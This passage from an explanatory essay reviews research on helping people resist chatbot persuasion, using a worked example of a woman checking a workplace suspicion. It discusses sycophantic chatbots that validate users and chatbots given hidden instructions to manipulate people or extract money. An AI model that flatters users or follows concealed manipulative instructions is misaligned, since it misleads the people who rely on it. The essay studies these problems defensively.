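The game may have worked partly as a warning. It included examples of manipulation, had players produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how models use emotional appeals and personalisation. A version that taught only how models are trained might have a smaller effect. Researchers could test this by comparing the full game with one that left out everything about persuasion.

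The trial was also small, with about 46 people for each combination of lesson and situation, and the result barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts. They used the persuasive chatbot soon after the lesson, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week.

Other lessons have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But in a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson didn't reduce students' reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that facts about the technology aren't enough and that people need to experience an AI system's failures for themselves.

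### Learning that one can be fooled

Research on advertising offers some evidence that first-hand experience helps. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people to recognise advertisements that relied on a false authority, such as someone who only looked like an expert. People resisted misleading advertisements better after the researchers showed them that one had just fooled them.

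This may work because it gets around the bias blind spot. Someone who hears that advertisements fool people can assume this means other people. That is harder to assume after seeing one's own favourable rating of a misleading advertisement.

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues tested a different kind of self-knowledge in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021). They showed British women ten advertisements for beauty products, half aimed at extraverts and half at introverts, and asked which ones targeted their own personality. In the first experiment, some women answered a questionnaire about extraversion beforehand and learned how they compared with others. They got 90% right, while those who had answered an unrelated questionnaire about technology got 64% right.

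The feedback partly gave away the answers, since the researchers used the same score to decide which advertisements matched each woman. In a second experiment, with 544 women, nobody learned her score until afterwards:

| What participants did before judging the advertisements | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Read about extraversion and answered questions about their own | 83% |
| Only read about extraversion | 72% |
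| Only read about attitudes to technology | 70% |
| Read about attitudes to technology and answered questions about their own | 67% |

Reading about the trait by itself didn't help the women much in recognising targeted advertisements, but thinking about their own personality did. However, the researchers had told them that the advertisements targeted personality types, which people would have to suspect for themselves in everyday life. The experiments also measured whether the women recognised targeting, not whether they resisted it, and someone can recognise that an advertisement targets her and still buy the product.

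Nobody seems to have tested either method with chatbots. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that feedback helped people tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one. But the participants may have learned which chatbot to distrust without learning anything about their own weaknesses.

A chatbot can also appeal to far more than one personality trait. If the woman has told it that her father used to call her a pushover, a questionnaire about extraversion won't prepare her for a reply that brings that up. Asking herself beforehand what she would hate to hear about herself might help more, but that is a guess.

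### Thinking first, reflecting and asking for a challenge

Better evidence supports deciding before seeing the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, or designing a system so that people have to think for themselves, for instance by committing to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explaining the recommendations did.

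People tended to perform worse with the designs they trusted and preferred. Cognitive forcing also helped most among people with a high need for cognition. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, such people were already less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers, so cognitive forcing may give the least help to the people most likely to follow them.

The method needs adapting for chatbots. The woman should write her decision down outside the conversation, because typing it there gives a sycophantic chatbot something to agree with. Much of the research also concerns choices between right and wrong answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that people who write with an AI often want to keep working without interruption. In that study, telling writers that an AI may have values of its own made them rely on it less.

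Reflection can weaken a belief even without new information. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes an experiment with people who believed a conspiracy theory but weren't completely certain of it. Some wrote about their reasons for believing it, and others wrote about their doubts. A third group discussed both with a chatbot that asked questions without supplying facts. Belief fell in all three groups, and the chatbot worked no better than the writing tasks.

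Reflection may not have caused all of the fall. The researchers chose people who had rated their belief between 6 and 9 out of 10, and people chosen for high ratings often give somewhat lower ones the next time. Those who said that having an accurate belief was extremely important to them showed no clear change. Reflecting on doubts also weakened ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as conspiracy beliefs. Reflection may therefore make people less certain without making them more accurate.

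People can also tell the chatbot to disagree. In earlier experiments, critical chatbots made people less extreme in their political views and more willing to apologise after a conflict. But researchers had set those chatbots up to be critical, and many people might not keep such a setting on. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose, more than half preferred an agreeable version to a neutral or challenging one.

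A chatbot that always disagrees is no more informative than one that always agrees. In the number game, random examples helped people more than examples chosen to contradict their guess. It is probably better to ask a chatbot for the strongest case on each side, and for facts that would help decide between them.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose the woman tries to use these findings. Before she opens the chatbot, she writes three lines on a piece of paper:

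- **What I want:** to hear that I'm right to be angry.
- **What I think:** he tried to take the credit for my work.
- **How sure I am:** 80%.

She then asks, "A colleague presented work that I had done. What could explain this, and how could I tell the explanations apart?" The chatbot suggests that he wanted the credit, that he was nervous and forgot to mention her, or that their manager had asked him to present.

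Next, she asks for the best case her colleague could make. The chatbot replies that he might point to any moment when he acknowledged her. She remembers that he thanked her at the end of the meeting, and lowers her figure to 70%.

She now looks for one fact that could settle the question, and decides to check whether her name is on the slides he sent round afterwards. Before opening the file, she estimates that there is a 10% chance of finding it there if he wanted the credit, and a 70% chance if he didn't. Bayesian updating then gives:

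- **Her name is there:** the odds fall from 70:30 to (70 × 0.1):(30 × 0.7), or 7:21, so her figure should fall to 25%.
- **Her name is missing:** the odds rise to (70 × 0.9):(30 × 0.3), or 63:9, so her figure should rise to about 88%.

Her name is on the first slide. She compares her new figure of 25% with the 80% she wrote down and can point to the two facts that changed her mind. If the figure had risen to 95% after a few sympathetic replies, she would have had good reason to distrust the increase, because the chatbot knew only what she had told it about the meeting.

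It is late, so she decides to wait until morning and ask a co-worker who was in the room.

The evidence for these steps varies a lot:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write down the wish | None with chatbots, but reasonable |
| Write down the view and a confidence figure | Deciding first reduced overreliance on AI in other tasks, and people often misremember their earlier views |
| Ask neutrally | Neutral questions made chatbots less sycophantic, but nobody measured whether the answers became more accurate |
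| Ask for the other side's case | Imagining the results of the opposite search reduced the effect of one-sided search terms |
| Check one decisive fact | Indirect support from research on sources |
| Compare the confidence figures | None, but reasonable |
| Wait or ask a person | No direct test, but reasonable |

The research on sources is encouraging but limited. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people also rely less on an AI when checking its answer is easier than working it out themselves. The woman's question about the slides fits this finding, because opening a file takes a minute, while working out her colleague's motives could take all night.

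The benefit of waiting is also uncertain. The effects of a persuasive conversation often fade over months, but this doesn't show that one night is enough. A co-worker who was at the meeting can add facts the chatbot lacks, but a close friend who wasn't there might take her side, as the chatbot might.

Nobody has tested the whole routine. The woman's estimates of 10% and 70% are guesses, and her wish to be right could influence them. Writing them down before opening the file at least stops her from adjusting them to fit what she finds. The routine takes perhaps 15 minutes, which is reasonable before confronting a colleague but too long for choosing a restaurant.

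### When distrust does more harm than good

If a warning halved the influence of everything a chatbot says, and the chatbot gave good advice nine times out of ten, the warning would reduce the influence of nine good answers for every bad one. It could still be worthwhile if the bad answer did enough harm, but bad answers to many everyday questions wouldn't.

The experiments show signs of this cost. LLMimic made people less likely both to donate to charity and to give in to the chatbot whose only aim was to get money, although the trial was too small to be sure about either result alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who learned the chatbot's aim considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest public health campaign might face the same reaction if it openly used a chatbot to persuade people.

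Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI after their warning. But they tested the warning only on political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. They didn't test whether it would also stop a chatbot from talking someone out of a false conspiracy theory.

Too little trust can already be a problem. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz questions, found that they ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong in 14.6% of cases, while they followed an incorrect suggestion and got it wrong in about 4%. A campaign against overreliance could therefore miss the more common mistake. The students were not necessarily too distrustful in general, though, since they may have had far fewer incorrect suggestions to follow.

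Protections should therefore aim for *discernment*, which means accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often study these two abilities separately. If a study checks only whether people reject more wrong answers, a protection can look successful even if it also makes them reject more right ones.

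Discernment does seem possible to teach. In the experiments by Sagarin and colleagues, training made advertisements with false authorities less persuasive and those with genuine authorities more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments on *inoculation*, in which people practise on weakened examples of manipulation before meeting the real thing. In those experiments, inoculation improved people's discernment without making them distrust everything.

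However, the same paper describes five studies in which inoculation helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and other fixed messages. Nobody knows how well the training carries over to conversations, where helpful and manipulative replies can alternate.

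Checking a decisive fact avoids much of this problem, because it can confirm a good answer as easily as expose a bad one. The woman would have become more confident in her suspicion if her name had been missing from the slides.

### Who should bear the burden?

Some people object that this advice makes users do work that developers should do. A developer can change a chatbot once for everyone, while users have to protect themselves in every conversation. If 100 million people each spent ten minutes a week checking answers, that would take almost 17 million hours a week. The results would also vary widely, since habits that take effort seem to help most among people who already enjoy thinking hard. Someone exhausted or in distress may be unable to follow a routine.

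Companies can also use warnings as an excuse to leave a problem alone. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues worry that warnings about sycophancy give people a false sense of protection, because they change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence. They recommend changing the chatbot itself, for example by having it include several perspectives or ask questions before validating users. Developers could have chatbots automatically turn users' opinions into neutral questions, as Dubois and colleagues did.

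Telling people about a chatbot's aim also depends on the company's cooperation. A fraudster won't publish the instructions that tell a chatbot to deceive people, and an advertiser might describe its own misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. EU law has required companies since August 2026 to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but this kind of information had no detectable effect on persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

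The reason to teach users to recognise manipulation is that they can't always wait for companies to act. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out that people can learn this without a platform's cooperation, and that the skills may remain useful when the technology changes. They recommend such training alongside other policies, including regulation. Even a perfectly honest chatbot would have only the woman's account, so she would still have to tell it that her colleague had thanked her.

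That is reasonable to expect of a user, but it is much less reasonable to expect her to detect hidden instructions or work out how far training on human ratings has biased an answer in her favour. The developer can test for that bias, and the business that wrote the instructions already knows what they contain.
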